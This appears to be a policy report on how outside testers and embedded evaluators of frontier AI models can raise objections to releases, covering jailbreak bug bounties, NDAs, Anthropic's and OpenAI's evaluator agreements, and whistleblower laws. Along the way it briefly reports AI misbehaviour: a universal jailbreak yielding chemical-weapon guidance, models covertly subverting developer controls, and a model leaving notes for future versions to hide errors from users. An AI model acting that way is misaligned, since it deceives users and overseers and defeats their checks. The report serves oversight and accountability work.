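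The study covers only the frameworks, so a zero doesn't show that a company interferes with evaluators or that its contracts allow it to. OpenAI scored 25 per cent for raising concerns because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but makes no commitment against retaliation, even though the separate policy of January 2026 strictly prohibits it. Companies can also break their commitments. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card.

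Some frameworks have changed, sometimes to outsiders' disadvantage. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give vetted red teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues took this change into account, but they scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. Anthropic's scores in the table therefore describe a framework that is no longer in force. The new version dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause on its own if safeguards were inadequate, a change the company explained at length.

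### Bug bounties

Software companies have for years run bug bounties, in which they invite outsiders to find security flaws and pay for the ones they accept. AI developers now run them for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A participant applies, signs an NDA, attacks the model and submits any successful attack. The company decides how serious the flaw is, whether to pay and when to fix it.

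In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both know these programmes from experience. Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. Researchers like them would benefit from the reforms they propose.

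Anthropic and OpenAI both grade submitted jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction by criteria that participants can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose a jailbreak without its express consent, even after it has fixed the problem. OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". A participant who discovers that the same attack works on a competitor's model may therefore not be allowed to warn the competitor.

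Anthropic runs a more open programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing an NDA, although Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Researchers may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly caused access to the model to be suspended within days of its launch over an alleged jailbreak. That episode shows that a single flaw can threaten a release, at least when a government takes it up.

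Even an open bounty is a poor way to object to a release, because the company judges each attack separately, by whether it worked and how bad the result was. Suppose a tester finds ten minor ways round a model's safeguards and concludes that the safeguards as a whole aren't ready. The company can grade each attack as low severity, pay for all ten and fix them one by one without ever having to consider postponing the launch. A tester who worries that three days were too few to test the model properly has no flaw to submit.

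Developers are more likely to listen to an established organisation, but they still decide how to respond. In Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, developers listen to its findings, then dispute how severe they are and set their own timetable for improving safeguards. They don't guarantee action on any particular finding. FAR.AI doesn't name the developers or describe the disputed findings, so nobody else can judge who was right. A developer may have good grounds for rating a jailbreak as less severe than its discoverer does, for example because a separate monitoring system would catch anyone who used it. But it also likes to boast that its models withstood outside attacks, which gives it a reason to rate a successful one as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals.

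Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI offer less, excluding jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines, and it directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not explain how the jailbreak worked, and they got no acknowledgement.

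xAI tells people to email problems with its models to a safety address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received an automated reply and nothing else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may ignore such reports because a written record could later help someone sue them for negligence. That is possible, but an understaffed safety team would explain the silence just as well, and xAI may have fixed the problem without telling him.

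Invited testers have permission to attack the model, but researchers outside these programmes also risk losing their accounts, because looking for harmful answers can break a developer's terms of use. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) found in *External researcher access to closed foundation models* that few developers ran adequate appeals processes for researchers whose accounts they suspended.

### One report for several recipients

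The FLARE-AI proposal would make flaws easier to report. Longpre and colleagues found that existing forms ranged from 7 fields, on one of OpenAI's, to 53, on the form from MITRE, an American research organisation. Only 3 of the 12 systems they surveyed allowed anonymous reports. Many AI researchers didn't know which reporting systems existed or which one to use.

A person using FLARE-AI first answers a few questions about the type of problem, and the form then shows only the relevant fields, six of which are required. The system turns the answers into a standard report, which the person can download or send to several developers, security organisations and incident databases at once. Somebody who finds a jailbreak that works on Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini would no longer have to fill in three forms. One of the partners is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated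 fixes for software vulnerabilities since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the project but point out that it is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part.

The FLARE-AI form would be most useful for released models, because an outside tester under an NDA generally couldn't send a report about an unreleased model to several recipients. The tester could still download the report and give it to the developer alone. FLARE-AI treats a flaw as something that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. If a tester thinks that a model complies with every policy but that the policies are too weak, the form could still help the tester set out the evidence clearly, though it wouldn't oblige the developer to answer the argument.

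### Is there a formal route of objection?

Under a written OpenAI policy, a paid tester can take an objection to the compliance department, whose staff can send it as far as the board. But no known public policy at the five companies gives an outside tester the right to a reasoned answer before launch, or requires the company to delay release until it has given one.

The developers' best reply is that testers don't need a separate route because their reports already reach the people who decide. OpenAI says that safety concerns take a lot of context to judge, so ordinary discussions are often the best place for them. Apollo gave its advice on Claude Opus 4 without knowing Anthropic's planned safeguards, so it would probably have gained more from talking to the staff responsible than from complaining to a compliance officer.

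Under Anthropic's previous framework, the chief executive and another senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decided whether to release a model. Before deployment, they shared their decision and "any external feedback" with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. It is unclear whether version 3.0 of the framework keeps this arrangement.

But a tester usually can't see what reached the decision-makers. Staff might summarise a long report as "the model was too willing to follow harmful instructions, and we have since retrained it". That summary could be accurate and still leave out that the tester had advised against release. The developer could remove the doubt by confirming to the tester that its leaders had read the advice. OpenAI's compliance staff could also check, but only if the tester suspected a problem and asked them in time.

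Some testers may already have stronger rights in their contracts. An evaluation firm's contract could entitle it to a meeting with the safety committee or a written answer before launch. Such terms could be confidential, so the lack of a published right doesn't prove that no tester has one. Individual experts and raters are the least likely to have negotiated these terms, so a published policy would matter most to them.

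## What can evaluators working inside a developer say, and can they affect a release?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of the most advanced AI. As a first step, he promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with the access of employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators can learn things that a tester with a week's access can't, such as how the developer trained a model and what its own staff worry about. But they can influence a release only if they are allowed to state their conclusions and somebody with authority over the launch listens.

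The pledges dealt with permission to publish, at least in general terms. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters. On 22 September OpenAI set out seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a jailbreak, because publishing it before it is fixed would help attackers. If the same delay applied to advice against a release, the model could be on sale before the public heard the advice.

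Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies also agreed to independent evaluation in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump in late September. The one-page accord doesn't say how the evaluations should work, so the companies and evaluators had to negotiate the details.

### The October talks over publication

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies were worried about their trade secrets, and one proposed safeguard was to have employees watch the evaluators at work. That might prevent leaks, but an engineer is less likely to criticise a launch plan to an evaluator while a colleague is listening.

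By 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the report of its demands did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and chose what to publish. But it confirmed that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while the two sides established a working relationship.

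OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose that it had made major redactions. But the clauses OpenAI published in 2025 define confidential information broadly enough to cover a tester's own work product. Under that definition, the company could redact advice against a release without claiming the right to approve the report.

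Reuters' sources were anonymous, and both companies' replies described their current positions, so it remains unclear what either had demanded on 5 October. The agreements that followed are better evidence than the report or the replies.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October. Reuters describes three tiers of evaluator, with more access and greater freedom to publish above the lowest.

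| Tier | Known evaluator | What the evaluator sees | Does Anthropic have to approve publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio | Material for a narrow investigation | Yes |
| Second | None named | More information | No, but it can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public |
| Third | METR | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | No, with publication rights similar to the second tier |

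SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If it concluded that the safeguards were too weak for the next model, it would need Anthropic's approval to tell the public, even if it left out every detail that could help an attacker. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review, so SecureBio has a reason to avoid a quarrel in the meantime.

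Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test Anthropic's models and check whether they behave as intended. Faculty's tier is unclear, though Anthropic says all its partnerships except METR's are at an early stage, with more limited rights. CNBC reports that Anthropic pays for this work but wrote in a September blog post that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

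METR has by far the best terms. Six of its employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

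The two accounts describe different restrictions on METR. Reuters reports that METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network). UA.News, relaying a report by TechCrunch, says Anthropic may remove the same three categories of information from METR's publications. Both may be true. An evaluator can still take into account a document it has seen but can't publish, but if it never sees the document, it may reach the wrong conclusion without knowing why. Customer data, for example, could matter to an objection if the evaluator wanted to know how often a fault had already affected real users.

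Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. The inspectors learn how a bank works day to day, as METR's staff would at Anthropic. But bank inspectors work for an authority that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and its main power is to publish.

### OpenAI's four agreements

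OpenAI announced its first embedded evaluators a month later, on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose three organisations that had tested or studied AI models for some time (Apollo Research, METR and Transluce) and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each has separate terms.

| Evaluator | Length | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
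| Apollo Research | Four months, with a team of six | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR | Not known | Misbehaviour during one large training run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope | Terms not known |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December 2026 | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | One report; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
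| Goodfire | Not known | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers; detailed terms not known |

Apollo will examine four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert OpenAI's controls, that strong tests don't provoke them to do so, that they haven't tried to in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get relevant code and training data for this work. Apollo will also see the models' written-out reasoning during training and the rewards they received, and it can question versions of the models saved during training.

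OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because the data could make OpenAI look bad. According to Apollo's terms as thezvi quotes them, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe its conditions and limits an essential part of the pilot.

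These promises are useful, though they would be difficult to enforce. Evidence that a safeguard is failing is usually both unfavourable to OpenAI and a security risk to publish, so OpenAI could have a valid reason to remove the passage it would least want readers to see. Readers would know that something was missing and how much Apollo thought it mattered, but they couldn't check the conclusion.

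METR's work at OpenAI is much narrower than its work at Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. In October METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". METR had also wanted to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example.

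Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, published the most detailed terms for working inside a developer. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce staff will work with a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, and read the models' raw reasoning. The staff can also see selected tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's safety case documentation, which sets out why OpenAI considers a model safe. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. The final report will list what Transluce requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI also has to approve the people Transluce sends.

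Goodfire's task is closest to ordinary contract work. It will help OpenAI monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and correct them. thezvi adds that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Goodfire's work could make a model safer before release, but helping to repair the model makes it awkward for Goodfire to judge whether the repair is good enough.

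### Employees' statements and the attestation rule

Apollo's rule on information from employees could be especially important to an objection. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that his team skipped a planned test to meet a launch date. Apollo can't publish this unless it establishes it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, a step called attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.

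Such a rule is reasonable because the engineer may be mistaken, or may not know that another team ran the test later, and publishing the claim after one conversation would be unfair to OpenAI. Apollo's right to report a refusal also puts some pressure on OpenAI to answer. But Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed, and OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If only two of them knew about the test, OpenAI could easily guess who had mentioned it. The public terms don't make clear how much Apollo could reveal about the engineer's claim if OpenAI refused to confirm it.

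Apollo can suggest people to interview. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who thinks only two of the four evaluators are really allowed to talk to employees. She points out that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also says none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work.

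An evaluator who can't read those discussions may not learn that the staff disagreed about a launch. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims. That may be true of the technical evidence, but Altman had promised "employee-like access", and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that.

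### Could these evaluators object to a release?

An evaluator who wanted to stop a launch would need answers to four practical questions, and the known terms of the agreements cover few of them.

| Agreement | Does it cover models about to be released? | May the evaluator advise against release? | Must anyone respond? | May the evaluator publish the advice before launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Probably, given METR's broad access | Not mentioned, but Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk | No known duty | Apparently, subject to redactions |
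| Anthropic and SecureBio | The current review covers a chapter of a risk report | Not mentioned | No known duty | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected unreleased models, which may include one due for launch | Not mentioned | No known duty to answer advice; OpenAI can decline attestation | Not clear |
| OpenAI and METR | Only if a model from the chosen training run is due for launch | Not mentioned | No known duty | Not known |
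| OpenAI and Transluce | At least one internal-only model | Not mentioned | No known duty, but a board committee gets the full findings | Apparently not |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Possibly, since it monitors training runs | Not mentioned | No known duty | Not known |

The known terms don't forbid evaluators from telling the developer privately that a model isn't ready. Apollo gave Anthropic such advice about an early version of Claude Opus 4 under an ordinary testing contract. But nobody appears to have asked the embedded evaluators whether a model should be released. Apollo could conclude, for instance, that training had rewarded a model for deceiving its developer, and OpenAI could accept this finding but still argue that its monitoring made the model safe enough to launch.

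METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest. If METR decided a week before a launch that Anthropic shouldn't release the model, it could apparently say so publicly, since the statement would contain no customer data, legal advice or model architecture. Anthropic could object that the model's existence was still secret, but none of the reported categories of restricted information clearly covers this. METR would still need to know the launch date and have time to finish its work. No known term requires Anthropic to postpone the launch or explain why it disagrees.

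METR has already published an unwelcome conclusion about Anthropic in its November report on the acceleration of the company's research. But the report came weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and it covered the pace of research rather than whether the model should go on sale.

Transluce is in nearly the opposite position. It can't publish results about internal-only models, and it expects its public report to cover only models that OpenAI has released. A model awaiting launch would presumably count as internal-only, so Transluce couldn't warn the public about it before then. The announcement doesn't explain what happens if OpenAI launches such a model during the six weeks.

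But Transluce has a better route to the people in charge than Nathan Labenz, who could reach a board member only through friends. Its complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that OpenAI has said can delay a release. Transluce can also take disagreements over access, redactions and other conditions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. This procedure is for disputes about the assessment, so the committee might not think it covers a disagreement over a launch. Even if it does, no known term requires the committee to answer before the launch.

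Timing is also a problem for Apollo. OpenAI launched three versions of GPT-6 between September and December 2026, so a four-month assessment could span several launches. The known terms don't tie either of Apollo's two reports to a launch. OpenAI's November protocols also include a section on "responsible disclosure periods", which could delay publication further.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The three employees whom OpenAI dismissed between the September pledges and the November agreements were safety researchers. According to thezvi, they had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak attributed the dismissals to contact with outside evaluators, while OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported in October that the company also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

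All three criticised the November terms. They said the arrangements made it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted to, and that the company had retreated from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, he saw outside evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why those talks were happening when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access.

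The researchers' criticism doesn't depend on why OpenAI dismissed them, because the published terms confirm that the company controls much of the evaluators' access. It approves Transluce's staff and selects the employees Apollo may interview. If the dismissals made an employee afraid to talk to evaluators, having to involve OpenAI would do little to reassure them. The researchers do have reason to resent OpenAI, and the company may have had grounds for the dismissals that it can't disclose.

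Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) similarly argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the evaluators examine, or set such different terms for each of them. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is a serious gap for someone considering an objection, because an evaluator who could show that OpenAI had skipped a required safety test would have a stronger case against a launch than one who merely thought the model was too risky.

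### Why the pilots may still be an advance

The best argument for embedding evaluators is that some dangers arise long before the final test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. A model may also do damage inside the company before its release, and the extent depends on the company's monitoring and controls. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Still, outsiders can't judge a company's internal controls by sending prompts to a model.

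Training records can also reveal faults that are hard to see in the finished model. According to UA.News, OpenAI found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes for future versions of itself, advising them to hide errors from users. A tester who received only the released model might never discover this. Apollo's team would have the training records and could look for similar behaviour. If the team wanted to object, it could then explain where the fault came from, an explanation missing from Apollo's original advice on Claude Opus 4.

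Four months is also much better than the three working days that the UK institute had with Claude Opus 4.6. But more time and material don't guarantee a better assessment. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so many transcripts that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Evaluators may also struggle to find enough people. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees and has placed six of them at Anthropic while preparing for work at OpenAI.

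The publication terms are also better than in most earlier tests. OpenAI's older clauses required its written approval for any publication. Apollo and Transluce now control their conclusions, and both can tell readers when OpenAI's restrictions affected them. OpenAI would also find it hard to drop a pilot quietly after seeing an unfavourable draft, as METR allowed for its Frontier Risk Report, because the pilots are public and people would notice if a promised report did not appear.

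Nathan Calvin called METR's assignment at OpenAI extremely narrow, but he considers the four pilot agreements reasonable collaborations. thezvi agrees and is glad that OpenAI signed them without being forced to. But OpenAI was under some pressure. It linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, and in the same week California sued it over 80 incidents that the state described as a loss of control, according to IT Pro. Public pressure may have helped produce the agreements, but OpenAI could let them lapse once that pressure fades.

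OpenAI and Transluce intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. OpenAI plans to give Transluce information on how it uses test results to decide whether to release models, though the details aren't final. Transluce might then be able to find out whether evaluators' warnings about past models reached the people who approved their release, and how those people responded.

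## Does the law protect an outside tester who reports a concern?

In the United States, it is risky for an evaluator to go to a regulator when a developer doesn't respond to their advice against a launch. The new state laws on advanced AI protect employees who report dangers but generally not outside testers, and releasing a dangerous model is often legal. European Union law covers more people and more kinds of concern, but it has applied to reports of violations of the EU's AI Act only since August 2026.

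### Which testers do the laws cover?

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has prohibited companies that train the largest AI models from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a serious danger, or making a contract that prevents the report. The law defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Outside testers often do this work, but the developer doesn't employ them.

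An evaluation firm's staff could point out that the definition doesn't specify whose employee the person must be. But the law also requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights, for example with a notice in the workplace, which suggests that legislators meant the developer's own staff. LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, concludes that evaluation providers get no protection for reporting a danger or helping a government investigation. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on long contracts could ask a court to treat them as an employee, but that argument would hardly help a virologist with a three-week contract.

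Legislators in California and New York considered protecting contractors. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 describes protections for "employees and contractors". New York's original RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also protected contractors and subcontractors. She signed amendments in March 2026 that removed the whole section on whistleblowers, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

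Contractors in New York can still use the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, which covers self-employed people who carry out work for a business and have no employees of their own. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leaves existing rights intact, so a freelance tester there may get more protection from section 740 than from the state's AI law.

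Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026 and uses the same definition of a covered employee as California's earlier law. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* notes that SB 315 also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to prohibit some retaliation. A freelance tester would have to check whether that law treats them as an employee.

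In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that would close much of this gap. It would protect independent contractors as well as current and former employees.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019) already covers almost anyone who learns of a breach of EU law through work, including the self-employed, volunteers, and people who work for a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. That should include the virologist, a rater at a staffing company and an evaluator who takes no fee. The directive also forbids retaliation against an organisation that the whistleblower owns or works for. This matters because a developer is more likely to drop an evaluation firm than to punish one of its researchers. Each member state has to write these rules into its own law.

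British law protects employees, other workers and many agency staff. It generally doesn't protect someone who runs their own business and has the developer as a client.

| Law or bill | Status in late 2026 | Does it protect a self-employed tester? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No |
| California's general whistleblower law | In force | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No; it has no whistleblower section |
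| New York Labor Law, section 740 | In force | Yes, if they have no employees |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Not under its own whistleblower section |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) | Proposed | It would |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Has covered the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Yes, through national laws |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | In force | Generally not |

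A staffing company usually employs raters, so an employment law may protect them from that company but still leave the developer free to end its contract with the company. The six Google raters who got their jobs back relied on their right to organise, not on a law about AI safety.

### What do auditors and verification bodies get?

California passed two more laws in 2026 for organisations that assess AI. One of them, SB 813, creates a category of "independent verification organisations", private bodies that the state recognises as competent to judge the risks of an AI system. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for selecting and regulating these bodies. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary, so developers don't have to hire a verification organisation.

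The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Auditors have until 2029 to register, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The paper's summary of the two laws mentions no protection for an auditor whose client retaliates.

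Under SB 813, each verification body must report annually to the agency and the Legislature. It could use the report to describe recurring problems, but the first report comes at least a year after the state recognises the body, which is too late to affect an imminent launch. An early draft would have given these bodies much more influence. They could have withdrawn a model's certification, and the developer of a certified model would have had an advantage in court if somebody sued over harm. Legislators removed both provisions.

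Illinois goes further and, from 2028, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer can still require confidentiality, restrict note-taking and keep the documents on its premises.

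The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on safety frameworks and public reports, so a company could pass by following a weak framework. The audit might reveal a skipped test, but the auditor isn't asked to judge whether a particular model should be released. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

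In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would similarly require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by bodies licensed through the Department of Commerce. Kalkar and colleagues mention no whistleblower protection in that bill either. A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give licensed verifiers immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would let a verifier publish an unfavourable report without fear of a ruinous lawsuit.

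### What can a tester report?

American whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report that somebody has broken the law. LawAI explains that California's general whistleblower law covers only such reports. A tester who thinks a launch is unsafe therefore needs to know whether it is also illegal.

Releasing a dangerous model usually isn't illegal in itself. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, but it sets no level of danger at which they must withhold one. New York's original RAISE Act forbade large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. A tester could have reported a reckless launch as a breach of that ban. The March amendments removed the ban, so a tester would now have to find some other violation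 to report.

A developer may break SB 53 if its framework promises a test for biological dangers and its staff skip the test. It may also break the law by making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. For example, a system card could be misleading in this way if it claimed that every outside biologist approved of the release when one had advised against it. But SB 53 only requires the developer to summarise how far outsiders took part, so leaving out their advice is probably legal as long as the rest of the card doesn't mislead.

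California also lets members of the public report "critical safety incidents". Most of these involve harm that has already happened, such as deaths after a developer lost control of a model. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. This category excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, which rules out results like Apollo Research's on Claude Opus 4. An embedded evaluator who found similar deception in ordinary training records would have a better case for reporting it.

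California's SB 53 lets covered employees report a specific and substantial danger to the public even if the developer has broken no law. Illinois copied this rule, but neither state's version covers the outside testers who may know most about the danger.

Even for employees, the law covers only dangers that come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and that nobody can calculate such figures for a new technology. A high threshold does spare regulators many minor disputes. LawAI also accepts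 that restricting the right to safety staff should produce better-informed reports, but that reasoning would also support including specialist outside testers.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports of a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths.

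In the EU, a dangerous release is more likely to be illegal. The AI Act (2024) requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health or safety. A tester could argue that releasing a model with inadequate safeguards breaks the law. The Whistleblower Directive protects reports of breaches that are very likely to happen, so the tester can report one before the launch. It also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it.

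EU law can protect a tester whose report turns out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe it. But the AI Act doesn't specify how much risk may remain after a developer has added safeguards, so a breach may be hard to show if the tester and the developer agree on the evidence but disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

UK law protects a worker who reports a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law has been broken. This protection is well suited to objections to a release, but it generally doesn't cover self-employed testers.

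### Which authorities take reports?

SB 53 protects covered employees who report concerns to California's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Outsiders can report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but that provision doesn't protect them. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. New York and Illinois laws include similar public reporting systems.

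Even a well-founded report may not stop a launch in California. LawAI notes that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken the law. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation of the AI rules. The state's fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages.

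The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. The tool accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets the office reply to the sender. A tester could use it to report a concern to the Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

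Speed is still a problem. The directive requires national authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and normally to respond on the substance within three months. A developer could announce, launch and replace a model in those three months.

The directive allows whistleblowers to go public if the authorities have failed to take appropriate action in time. Whistleblowers can also go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage. Releasing a downloadable model that could help people make biological weapons might meet this condition, because the developer can't take the model back. A tester who just wanted another two weeks of testing would have a much weaker claim.

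### Does the non-disclosure agreement still apply?

Two federal rules limit what an American developer can do with an NDA, and both apply to outside testers as well as employees.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A tester with evidence that a developer broke SB 53 could therefore send it to California's Attorney General, even if it reveals how the developer trained the model. The immunity doesn't cover giving that evidence to a journalist.

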